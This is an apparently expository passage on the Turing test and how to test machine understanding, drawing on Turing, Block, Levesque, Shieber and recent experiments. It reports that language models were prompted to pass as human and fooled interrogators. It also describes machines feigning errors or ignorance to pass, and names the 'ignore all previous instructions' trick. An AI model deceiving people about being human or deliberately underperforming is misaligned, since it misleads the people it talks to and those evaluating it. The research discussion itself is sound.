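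The interrogator judges who the players are, and the quality of their answers matters only as a clue to that. In Turing's specimen questions, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, which may be a slip, but it fits his later remark in the paper that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The refusal and the wrong sum would both lose marks in an examination, but they help the witness pass as human in the imitation game because many people would respond the same way.

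### The sonnet examination

Turing's example of an oral exam works differently. The witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner gets the witness to agree that Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, rather than a special one like Christmas.

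Here the examiner bases each question on the previous answer, and doesn't need to have planned them in advance. His second suggestion avoids the fault the witness found in his first, so the witness can't repeat the objection. A witness who had memorised a commentary on the poem might know about the metre, but the commentary probably wouldn't cover whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to Christmas.

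The oral exam is also scored differently. It has no human player to compare the witness with, so the examiner has to decide whether the witness's answers are good. A machine could say at the start that it was a machine without hurting its score. The exam therefore keeps the advantage of follow-up questions without rewarding a machine for pretending to be human.

### Two readings of a pass

Daniel Dennett (1985), in *Can Machines Think?*, gave the best-known defence of open questioning. He compared it to a quick test for whether a city is great. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that has all of these will almost certainly have many other attractions, even though these few are not what makes it great. Dennett thought conversation was the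 same kind of test. Because it can turn to any topic, he argued that a machine able to win the unrestricted game would be able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, an inference that would fail if the topics were restricted.

Dennett also saw how the city test could go wrong. The chamber of commerce of a small town in Montana could hire a few dozen musicians, some basketball players and one specialised cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. The town could pass this way because it knows what the visitor will check. A machine's designers would find this harder as long as they can't guess the questions, so Dennett's argument depends on interrogators making full use of their freedom to choose them.

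The philosopher James Moor treated a pass as evidence, as Dennett's city test does, and wrote that if a machine passed a rigorous Turing test, we would have good enough evidence to infer that it was intelligent. One attraction of this view is that later evidence can overturn the conclusion, for example if the machine does well in one game and badly in the next ten.

Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, thinks Moor misread Turing. She cites a 1948 report in which Turing described an experiment with his paper machine for chess. A rather poor player plays an opponent in another room, who is either a second poor player or someone working through the machine's instructions, and he may find it hard to tell which. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and he called intelligence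 an "emotional concept". Proudfoot concludes that the game measures the judge's response, and that this response is part of what makes a machine intelligent. If she is right, there is no fact about the machine alone that Moor's evidence could support.

Proudfoot may well be right about Turing, who said in a 1952 broadcast that he didn't want to give a definition of thinking. But whether a pupil can tell which numbers are prime doesn't depend on who is watching. For claims of this kind, a tester needs something like Moor's reading, and the judges' verdicts are useful only if they vary with what the subject understands. Proudfoot's account then becomes a warning that a change of judges may change the score of the same machine.

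### Judges who err in both directions

Judges may be too easily fooled, as ELIZA's users were, although Turing's interrogator, unlike those users, is looking for a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a machine has to survive such questioning over a reasonably large number of trials.

Publicised contests have not always met this condition. In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, and some people announced that it had passed the Turing test. The encyclopedia notes that the trial was very small and that a program called PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991. Goostman's character also gave it an excuse for clumsy English and gaps in knowledge, and a judge who accepts that excuse stops counting wrong answers against the machine.

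Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, also worried about the opposite error, that a judge might reject an intelligent machine because something in its style was machine-like. Turing had raised a similar objection, remarking that a man who pretended to be a machine would make "a very poor showing" because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. He called the objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine succeeded anyway. That is a reasonable defence of counting a pass as evidence of understanding, but it means that a failure is very little evidence that a machine doesn't understand.

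In experiments with a two-player version of the game, judges have mistaken machines for people and people for machines. The interrogator talks to a single contestant and has to say whether it is a person or a computer. Turing proposed this version in 1952, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran such games on a public website, where interrogators judged ELIZA to be human 22 per cent of the time and real people 66 per cent of the time. Their controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), gave almost the same figures, 22 per cent for ELIZA and 67 per cent for people. Interrogators in that experiment judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time.

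### The three-party experiment

In a two-player test, with only one witness, a judge can go wrong just by being too suspicious or too trusting in general. If there are two witnesses, always one human and one machine, the judge has to compare them. Jones and Bergen used this arrangement in an experiment first circulated in 2025 and reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

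The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human, how confident they were and why. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, so an interrogator typically sent each witness about four messages.

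The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Before the conversation, all three models got a basic prompt, which contained some background, such as recent news, and written instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also got a persona prompt, with instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

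A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human:

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
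| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent, since a rate near 50 per cent might otherwise only mean that the interrogators weren't paying attention. Interrogators beat ELIZA in both groups, and both models with personas passed.

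This criterion is easier to meet with fewer games, because a small sample rarely shows a significant difference. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42 per cent of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below 50 per cent. With the persona prompt, its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, so that result doesn't have this weakness.

But a win rate of 73 per cent means that the interrogators could tell the witnesses apart, since otherwise they would have picked the machine as the human only about half the time. They noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in nearly three games out of four. One would expect this from Proudfoot's account, because the result depends on what people currently think a human sounds like.

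ELIZA's score also shows that Turing's forecast is a weak pass mark. Using rules written in the 1960s, ELIZA won 27 per cent of its games on Prolific, close to the 30 per cent that would have fulfilled the forecast.

### Longer games and stricter judges

Four messages per witness is a very small sample of the possible inputs, which can be about any topic people can type about. Longer conversations should favour the interrogator, and some results fit this. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, describe a three-party experiment by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time. In another experiment, by Restrepo Echavarría, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten WhatsApp sessions of about seven minutes. Both experiments used older models than GPT-4.5, and ten sessions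 are very few, so these results don't show how much of the difference was due to time.

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 Prolific participants and fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 and LLaMa. The median conversation length rose to 22 messages. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models passed at this length too. Extra time alone evidently isn't enough to expose them, at least when ordinary people use it as they like.

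Rahimov and his colleagues blame the test conditions instead. They object that Jones and Bergen's participants switched between roles, took no quiz to check that they understood the instructions, and earned no bonus for a correct verdict. They regard the number of people who failed to spot ELIZA as a sign that the set-up was flawed. In their own experiment they tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. In the simple test, participants chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always the model. In the stricter test, each interrogator spent five minutes with a person and the model side by side, after a quiz, and both humans earned a bonus if the interrogator was right.

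The share of correct identifications rose from 28 out of 41 in the simple test to 27 out of 29 in the stricter one. When the model was prompted to act like a person with quirks and typing errors, the share rose from 18 out of 41 to 22 out of 31. The stricter conditions clearly helped, but the experiment can't show which of them did, because the time, the comparison, the quiz and the bonus all changed together. With the human-like prompt, judges were right 71 per cent of the time in the stricter test, so a model that was tiny by the standards of 2025 came within a point or so of fulfilling Turing's forecast under conditions its testers considered rigorous.

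They also recommend judges with experience of detecting language models, although their own judges were paid workers recruited online. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but in the three-party experiment neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect.

Specialised machines make much better judges. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave programs 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party experiment and asked which witness was human. The interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, in 89 per cent. The persona prompt, which had badly misled people, also cut Opus's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent, but made little difference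 to GPTZero. Some of these programs came out after the witness models and may have had an advantage from training on text those models wrote.

The transcripts therefore contained clues that people missed, but a judge good enough to catch them would not necessarily be testing understanding. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in word choice, and its accuracy fell to 59 per cent on ELIZA, whose replies almost any attentive reader would recognise as a machine's. GPTZero is close to the judge Block worried about, who could reject a witness for its style even if every answer was excellent.

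### Mistakes that help a machine pass

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, objected that the game rewards a machine for hiding how much it knows or how fast it calculates. The reasons interrogators gave in the three-party experiment support this objection. Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One interrogator said that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know", and another picked a witness as the human because it had made an error. With judges like these, a correct answer to a hard question can lower a machine's chance of winning, even though it would be evidence of understanding in an examination.

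Robert French (1990) argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that a machine would need a human life as well as human limitations to pass. His interrogator first asks a group of people to rate how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well a pen would serve as a weapon. People give broadly similar ratings without being able to explain them, because the ratings depend on associations built up over years. The interrogator then puts the same questions to both witnesses and sees whose ratings are closer to the group's. French thought that this would expose a machine without those years of experience, however intelligent it was. His argument is more specific than the claim in *Peeking Behind the Screen* that passing requires a human body and history, because it includes questions the interrogator can ask.

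This is a sound objection to treating failure as a lack of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Turing claimed only that success is good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence. French's prediction that machines would fail is now less secure. In the three-party experiment, questions about human experience were among the least effective, and Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. That text may also contain traces of the associations French had in mind. But asking a witness to describe love is an easier test than French's, since many different answers will sound human. His method compares a whole set of ratings with a group average, and small oddities could add up over dozens of questions.

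A tester interested in understanding has little reason to ask such questions. Someone who grew up in a country without breakfast cereals might give "Flugblogs" an unusual rating as a cereal name and still understand English well.

### Small talk as evidence

Dennett's defence depends on interrogators using their freedom, but most made little use of it. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the three-party games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. One game could involve several strategies. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, which is roughly 120 games, or about twenty for each of the six machine witnesses. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre or used a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. Interrogators most often cited linguistic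 style (27 per cent of cases) and the flow of the interaction (23 per cent) as reasons for their verdicts.

Bonuses don't seem to stop judges from making small talk. In Rahimov and colleagues' stricter test, weather was the most common topic when the model had its persona prompt, accounting for 11 of the 31 conversations.

A pass is therefore good evidence against some rival explanations and almost none against others. GPT-4.5 with its persona won more than three times as often as ELIZA, so it was not relying on tricks as crude as ELIZA's. But a machine that had learned to chat like a student and could not reason about anything difficult would do about as well at small talk as a machine that could, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Bender and Koller's octopus would also go undetected, since small talk is the part of the conversation they expect it to handle.

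The persona results support the same conclusion. A description of an introverted young person who uses slang adds nothing to a model's grasp of arithmetic or natural selection, yet it raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent. The prompt may have added more than a disguise, since keeping up a character through an unpredictable conversation is a skill, and a model has to make some use of the description to do it. According to UC San Diego's account, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes. The comparison between GPT-4o and ELIZA is harder to explain away, because GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA even though it can answer a vast range of questions that ELIZA can't.

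A tester could keep the open conversation and change the scoring rule, as in the sonnet examination. The interrogator would know that the subject was a machine and pursue a topic as far as possible, and specialists would mark the answers without knowing who gave them. This removes the reward for typing errors and feigned ignorance, but it does not make the scores comparable, because an examiner who builds each question on the last answer will ask each subject different questions. One machine may get a lower mark than another because its examiner was more persistent.

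## Ruling out stored answers

Dennett's small town in Montana can pass for a great city only because its residents know what the visitor will check. In 1981, Block described in detail a machine whose makers had prepared for every check anyone could make. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already remarked in 1956 that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of replies to all possible inputs would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) calls Block's version the strongest argument yet against Turing's test.

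### The look-up machine

Block's machine takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour. A typist can produce only so many letters in that time, so the number of different conversations is finite, though very large. Block supposes that a team of programmers with a huge grant lists all the conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

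1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
5. It carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

A version that needs less storage uses a tree, with one reply to each possible opening and, below that reply, a branch for everything the interrogator might say next. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the machine also has to store the timing of its replies. If it divided 40,803 by 203 as fast as it said hello, the interrogator would know it was a machine.

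If the programmers have done their job, the machine has a sensible reply to everything, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

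Block's objection is much narrower than Searle's, which applies to every program. Block thinks that a machine could be intelligent, and so could Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right outputs, looking them up, involves no intelligence. By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, so his lookup machine is also a problem for tests of understanding.

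### Dispositions and capacities

A pass may be a fluke, so people who want to define intelligence by behaviour usually define it as a disposition to respond sensibly. Block describes a disposition, to a first approximation, as a set of conditionals linking inputs to outputs:

- If input i₁ occurs, the subject gives output o₁.
- If input i₂ occurs, the subject gives output o₂, and so on.

But a woman may understand a question without being disposed to answer it, because she is paralysed or has decided to play dumb. Block therefore turns to capacities, whose conditionals also mention internal states:

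- If the subject is in state s₁ and input i₁ occurs, the subject gives output o₁.
- If the subject is in state s₂ and input i₂ occurs, the subject gives output o₂, and so on.

In a person, these states would include suitable beliefs and desires, and working organs of hearing and speech. In a machine, intact fuses might be enough. The paralysed woman has the capacity to answer because she would answer if her nerves worked and she wanted to.

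Block's look-up machine has both the disposition and the capacity to respond sensibly, so he concludes that neither is enough for intelligence. Even if he is wrong, the distinction between disposition and capacity is useful to a tester, because a subject that gives one wrong answer may still have the capacity to answer correctly.

A claim about capacity must limit which internal states may change, or everyone would have every capacity. Block remarks that surgeons might conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but it doesn't follow that he had the capacity to bear children. Similarly, a language model probably had the capacity all along if it answers correctly once the instructions are clearer, but probably lacked it if its makers first had to train it further on the topic.

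### Too big to build

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. To estimate its size, Block starts with George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

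McDermott's estimate is larger still. Even when he limits the judge to 500 characters per turn and to common words, a few names and punctuation marks, he counts about 3 × 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. For an hour-long conversation with fifty exchanges, the total exceeds 10^17,000.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute one. We also don't need a better definition to reject a bad one, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

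He also suggests that matter may be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the whole table might fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

As with the Chinese room, the right behaviour can be good evidence of understanding without guaranteeing it. A tester who is sure that no table of stored answers can exist gives such a table a starting probability of zero, and no number of correct answers will raise that probability.

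Another of Block's suggestions is harder for a tester to dismiss. People misread sentences, lose interest and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a much smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objects that nobody has shown how to do this. A program might store the interrogator's name once instead of keeping a separate tree for every name, but such savings barely reduce a number like 10^17,000. He thinks that anyone who found large enough savings would be doing serious AI research, and the result might no longer be a trivial machine. His objection rightly leaves it to anyone who proposes such a machine to show that it can be built, but it doesn't show that a mixture of memory and tricks must fail in a short or undemanding conversation.

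### Is the table really stupid?

McDermott thinks most people who hear of Block's machine are too quick to agree that it isn't intelligent. Suppose someone has written a program that models a human mind well enough to talk for an hour. Another program could run it on every possible conversation and store the replies in a table. The table would be an "optimised" version of the original program, and McDermott argues that anyone willing to credit the original with mental states should be willing to credit the table with them too.

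He excludes tables that people wrote, such as the one by Block's programmers, because the interrogator would in effect be talking to those people after a delay. He concludes only that nobody can dismiss the possibility of an intelligent table out of hand.

Storing a program's replies may not preserve the thinking that went into them. If a student works out every answer and gives her notes to a friend, the friend can read out correct answers without understanding them. McDermott would say the right comparison is with the notes as a whole, not the friend, much as defenders of the systems reply point to the whole room. But the notes don't seem to understand anything either.

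Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, whatever its internal processes are like. On his view, the example supports a form of behaviourism. Block stipulates that the machine's replies are as sensible as a person's, so the difference presumably has to lie in something wider that a tester can't observe from the replies alone, such as the fact that every reply was fixed before the conversation began.

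### The Summation Room

Nobody knows what a rule book for Chinese conversation would contain, which makes it hard to say what someone who memorised it would learn. Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) therefore replaces the Chinese room with one whose task is simple enough to analyse. A person who can't add sits inside, receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to pass back their sum.

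Levesque first gives the person Book A, which has a chapter for each of the ten billion possible first numbers. Each chapter has a section for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers, with the correct sum at the end of every path. The person follows the path for the given numbers and copies out the sum. This is clearly not adding, but the book would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so the book would need about 10^100 entries for every atom.

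A partial table would not help much. Levesque considers one with 10^20 entries, which he thought was about the most anyone could build at the time. The chance that it contains a randomly drawn list is 10^20 ÷ 10^200, or 1 in 10^180, so a machine relying on it would almost certainly fail when tested on a single random list.

Book B does the same job in a few pages, using four procedures:

1. Look up two digits in a ten-by-ten table, which gives 13 for 6 and 7, for instance.
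2. Use the table three times to combine one digit with a three-digit number.
3. Repeat this twenty times to work down a column of twenty digits.
4. Start with the rightmost column, write down the last digit of the result and carry the other two to the next column, then continue leftwards through all ten columns.

If the rightmost column comes to 087, the person writes 7 and starts the next column at 008. The whole sum takes 600 look-ups in a table of 100 entries instead of one look-up in a table of 10^200 entries.

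### Is following the book adding?

Levesque says that a person who follows Book B is literally adding, even if she has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the symbols stand for numbers. People can know how to do something without knowing every correct description of it. If Bob speaks French, and French is Alice's first language, then Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, whether or not he knows that it is hers.

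Levesque counts following Book B as addition and following the other book as looking things up, even though Book B also uses a table. With Book B, the person takes the problem apart and combines the partial results, and the size of the table doesn't matter. With a table for pairs of two-digit numbers, she would be adding in base 100. With a device that stored the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, she could add the twenty numbers in base ten billion. In both cases she would still be combining partial results, and a small change to the instructions would let her handle longer lists. But if she only had to add two ten-digit numbers and got each answer from the device in one step, Levesque would not say that she could add.

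He then claims that any workable method of adding the twenty numbers would count as addition, as long as it needed no outside help and could easily handle other lists. A method discovered in 1962 multiplies long numbers in far fewer steps than the one taught in schools, but it is still multiplication.

This seems right about the ability to add, but most people mean more than that by understanding addition. Someone who has learned Book B by heart may have no idea that the procedure would tell her whether she has enough money for two train tickets. Searle, who denied that his adding machine understood anything, could agree that she adds and still deny that she understands. A tester who wants to claim that a machine understands addition has to include word problems, rough estimates and other people's mistakes among the inputs.

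### From sums to Chinese

Levesque attacks Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which Searle imagines memorising the whole rule book and still understanding no Chinese. That answer requires a book that produces the right behaviour without teaching the ability. Levesque asks why anyone should expect to find such a book for unrestricted conversation if none exists even for sums, where the subject answers one 200-digit message with at most twelve digits.

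He admits that at present we can only "wave our hands" about the Chinese book. The Chinese case also differs from addition in what correct answers show. Someone who can produce the right sums by any general method can add, because there is nothing more to the ability. Searle and his critics disagree about whether someone who can produce the right Chinese replies by any general method thereby understands Chinese.

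A program can also evade questions in conversation, whereas its answer to a sum is either right or wrong. ELIZA fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, though its rules would not produce a single correct total in the Summation Room. Levesque guards against evasion by requiring the conversation to be natural, cooperative, unrestricted and as long as necessary, so his comparison barely applies to a few minutes of small talk.

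The argument about size still applies to Chinese conversation, which has too many possible inputs for anyone to list the replies. A good performance over the whole range would therefore rule out Book A's method, but not a man who follows clever rules without understanding them.

### From a random sample to a capacity

No tester can try the whole range, so the argument about size depends on generalising from a few answers to the rest. To do this, Shieber borrows the interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which someone checks a claim by asking random questions, with a small, known chance of error.

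Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are really different, while Victoria suspects they are the same network drawn differently. She secretly picks one at random, redraws it with the dots moved around, and asks Peter which one she picked. If the networks are different, Peter can always tell, given enough computing power. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

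Shieber applies the same reasoning to ability. Suppose a subject has a general capacity if it would answer correctly for more than half of the inputs in the range. A tester draws k inputs at random and passes any subject that gets more than 75 per cent of them right. The tester needs to know how often a subject without the capacity would pass by luck.

The worst case is a subject that is right on exactly half of the range. The average number of wrong answers it would give is μ = k/2. To pass, it must give fewer than k/4, which is less than half of that average. A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits the chance that a count of independent events falls short of its average by a fraction δ or more:

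P(count ≤ (1 − δ)μ) ≤ e^(−μδ²/2)

Putting in μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2 gives

P(passing by luck) ≤ e^(−(k/2)(1/2)²/2) = e^(−k/16)

The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows. It is also very cautious, as an exact calculation for the worst case shows:

| Random inputs (k) | Upper limit from e^(−k/16) | Exact chance for a subject right on half the range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 170 |
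| 100 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 11 million |
| 300 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^8 | 1 in 4 × 10^18 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 | 1 in 4 × 10^58 |

For 300 inputs, Shieber gives the chance as 1 in 10^10, both in this paper and in a shorter version, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), but his formula doesn't give that figure until k reaches 369. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the exact chance is far smaller than both the printed figure and the one his formula gives for 300 inputs. He is still right that one would expect no false passes if all of humanity took the test.

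Being right on half the range is a low standard, and a higher one needs more questions. If the claim is that the subject would be right on more than 80 per cent of the range, and the pass mark is 90 per cent, Shieber's general formula gives an upper limit of e^(−k/40) for k questions. With a hundred questions, that is still about 1 in 12. The pass mark can't go much higher, because people who understand the material also make mistakes.

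### Random draws from what?

As Shieber notes, the bound assumes that the tester draws each input independently and that every input in the range is equally likely. This is easy to arrange in the Summation Room, where the range is every list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The tester can draw each list by rolling a ten-sided die 200 times, once for each digit.

Conversation has no obvious equivalent. Almost every string of 500 characters is gibberish, so a program that always said "Sorry, I don't follow" would reply sensibly to nearly all of them. For a random draw to be useful, the tester first has to define a range that leaves out the gibberish and decide how much of it should be small talk, law, cookery and so on. The result then applies to that range, and someone who prefers a different mixture can fairly say that it doesn't answer their question.

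Human interrogators don't choose questions at random. Suppose that small talk makes up a tenth of the stated range, and that a subject handles all of it well but only 30 per cent of everything else. The subject is right on 37 per cent of the range, so it lacks the capacity. If interrogators spend 80 per cent of their questions on small talk, its expected score is 86 per cent. It will usually pass, and asking more questions with the same bias makes a pass more likely.

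An interrogator who bases each question on the last answer also breaks the assumption. Shieber thinks such an interrogator could in theory make errors even rarer, as a good oral examiner does by asking more about a weak point, but the formula no longer gives the error rate.

The assumption also explains why a transcript is less convincing to its readers than to the person who asked the questions. Only that person knows whether the questions were drawn at random. Researchers in the field call it a "cooked demo" when the person asking sticks to topics that the program handles well. A reader can't tell a cooked demo from a fair test by looking at the transcript, so an outsider needs to know how the testers drew the inputs as well as what the subject answered.

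### How short a conversation is enough

Random sampling can establish that a subject would do well on most of the range, but Block's machine would do well on all of it. Shieber therefore adds a premise from physics, that the universe can hold only a limited amount of storage. Memorising a fixed set of conversations takes storage in proportion to their total length, but memorising replies for half of all possible conversations takes storage that grows exponentially with the length of a conversation, so beyond some length the machine would not fit in the universe.

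To find that length, Shieber starts with a deliberately generous estimate that the universe can store 10^200 bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because each letter is partly predictable from those before it. So there are about 2^n ordinary English texts of n characters, and the table becomes too large to store when 2^n reaches 10^200. This happens at around 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

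The result hardly depends on the physics. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or four minutes of talk. Storing replies for half of the conversations instead of all of them would raise the limit by only one character. The tree version needs only one reply at each point, so perhaps only the interrogator's words should count towards the limit, but that would lengthen the conversation by a few minutes at most.

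Shieber claims that Block's argument fails against any machine that could exist. He doesn't claim to have shown that a machine that passes is intelligent, and he says that some other argument may still succeed. Block's paper offers another candidate, a robot that works out your replies from a complete description of your psychology. It needs no enormous table, so the arguments from sampling and physics don't apply to it. Block thought it arguable that such a robot doesn't think, though Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far.

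Random questions also don't rule out hidden help. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges would find its conversation convincing, because each would be talking to a person. The tester therefore has to make sure that the subject can't consult anyone else.

### Language models and their memories

The same calculation applies to LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the three-party experiment. It has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each hold about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. By Shieber's measure, a table of that size could cover all ordinary English inputs only up to about 43 characters, or nine words. A model that responds sensibly to most paragraph-long inputs is therefore not using a complete table of replies.

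Such a model doesn't work like a table either. Block's machine has no reply to an input that its makers left out, whereas a language model puts every input through the same series of calculations, using the same stored numbers, and always produces a prediction of what comes next. The prediction may be poor, but it doesn't depend on anyone having prepared for that input.

Even so, the model may have memorised many particular texts. The storage needed for a fixed list grows only in proportion to its length, and a thousand exam questions with their answers, at 500 characters each, take up half a megabyte. Shieber's argument does not rule out that a model has stored all of them.

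The argument from storage therefore works only if the model could not have been trained specifically on the test questions. A published list of questions may not meet this condition, but twenty ten-digit numbers drawn at random on the day of the test almost certainly do.

### Looking inside

Block requires the right outputs to come from the right kind of process. He says that his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. A critic had suggested adding a condition to the behavioural definition, that the subject must avoid an explosive growth in search. Block replied that this concedes his point, since the condition concerns what happens inside the subject. Shieber answers that behaviour, together with some physics, can show that a subject meets a condition of this kind.

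Another way to meet Block's demand is to examine the machine's internal workings directly. Suppose a language model adds long numbers correctly, and researchers think they have found the part of its internal state that holds the digit carried from the units column. They can increase that digit by one while the model is working and leave everything else alone. If the model adds by carrying, its answer should be exactly ten too high, even for sums that nobody has tried before. A look-up table has no carried digit to change, and altering one entry changes only one answer. Like a probe, this intervention tests explanations that predict different results, but the researchers change the model's internal state instead of the question.

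Evidence of this kind supplements a behavioural test but does not replace it. A model may carry digits on some sums and recall the answers to others, so researchers still have to test sums from across the range to find out how often it carries. They also have to know which internal states to look for. The carried digit is an obvious candidate for addition, but nobody has a comparable list for understanding a story. Finding the carried digit would also not persuade Searle that the model understands addition.

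## Pairing inputs that differ in one respect

Researchers who raise a carried digit by one change a single thing inside a model and predict the effect on its answer. A tester who can't look inside the model can change a single thing in the question instead. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, deleting the remark that five of them are small should leave the answer at 190, while changing Friday's 44 kiwis to 45 should raise it to 193. The tester writes down both predictions before giving the subject either version. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to look at the answers first and then find a reason to accept them.

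The two changes expose different faults. A subject that subtracts the small kiwis will change its answer when the remark about them disappears, although the answer should stay the same. A subject that has memorised 190 as the answer to the Oliver problem will still give 190 when Friday's number increases, although the answer should go up. A test needs both sorts of change, because a machine that answers 190 to everything will give the same answer with or without an irrelevant detail.

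### Scoring two answers as one

Suppose a tester pairs questions that offer the same two answers but have different right answers. The subject gets a point only if it answers both questions correctly. A subject that reacts only to something the questions share, such as their topic, gives the same answer to both, so it gets one right and one wrong and earns no point.

| Subject | Questions right | Pairs right |
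|---|---|---|
| Understands, but slips on one question in twenty | 95% | 90% |
| Understands 60 per cent of pairs and follows a shared cue on the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Follows a shared cue throughout | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |

Scoring questions in pairs helps distinguish a subject that follows a cue from one that guesses at random. A pair score well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing is a sign that the subject is answering systematically, even if its score on single questions looks like guesswork.

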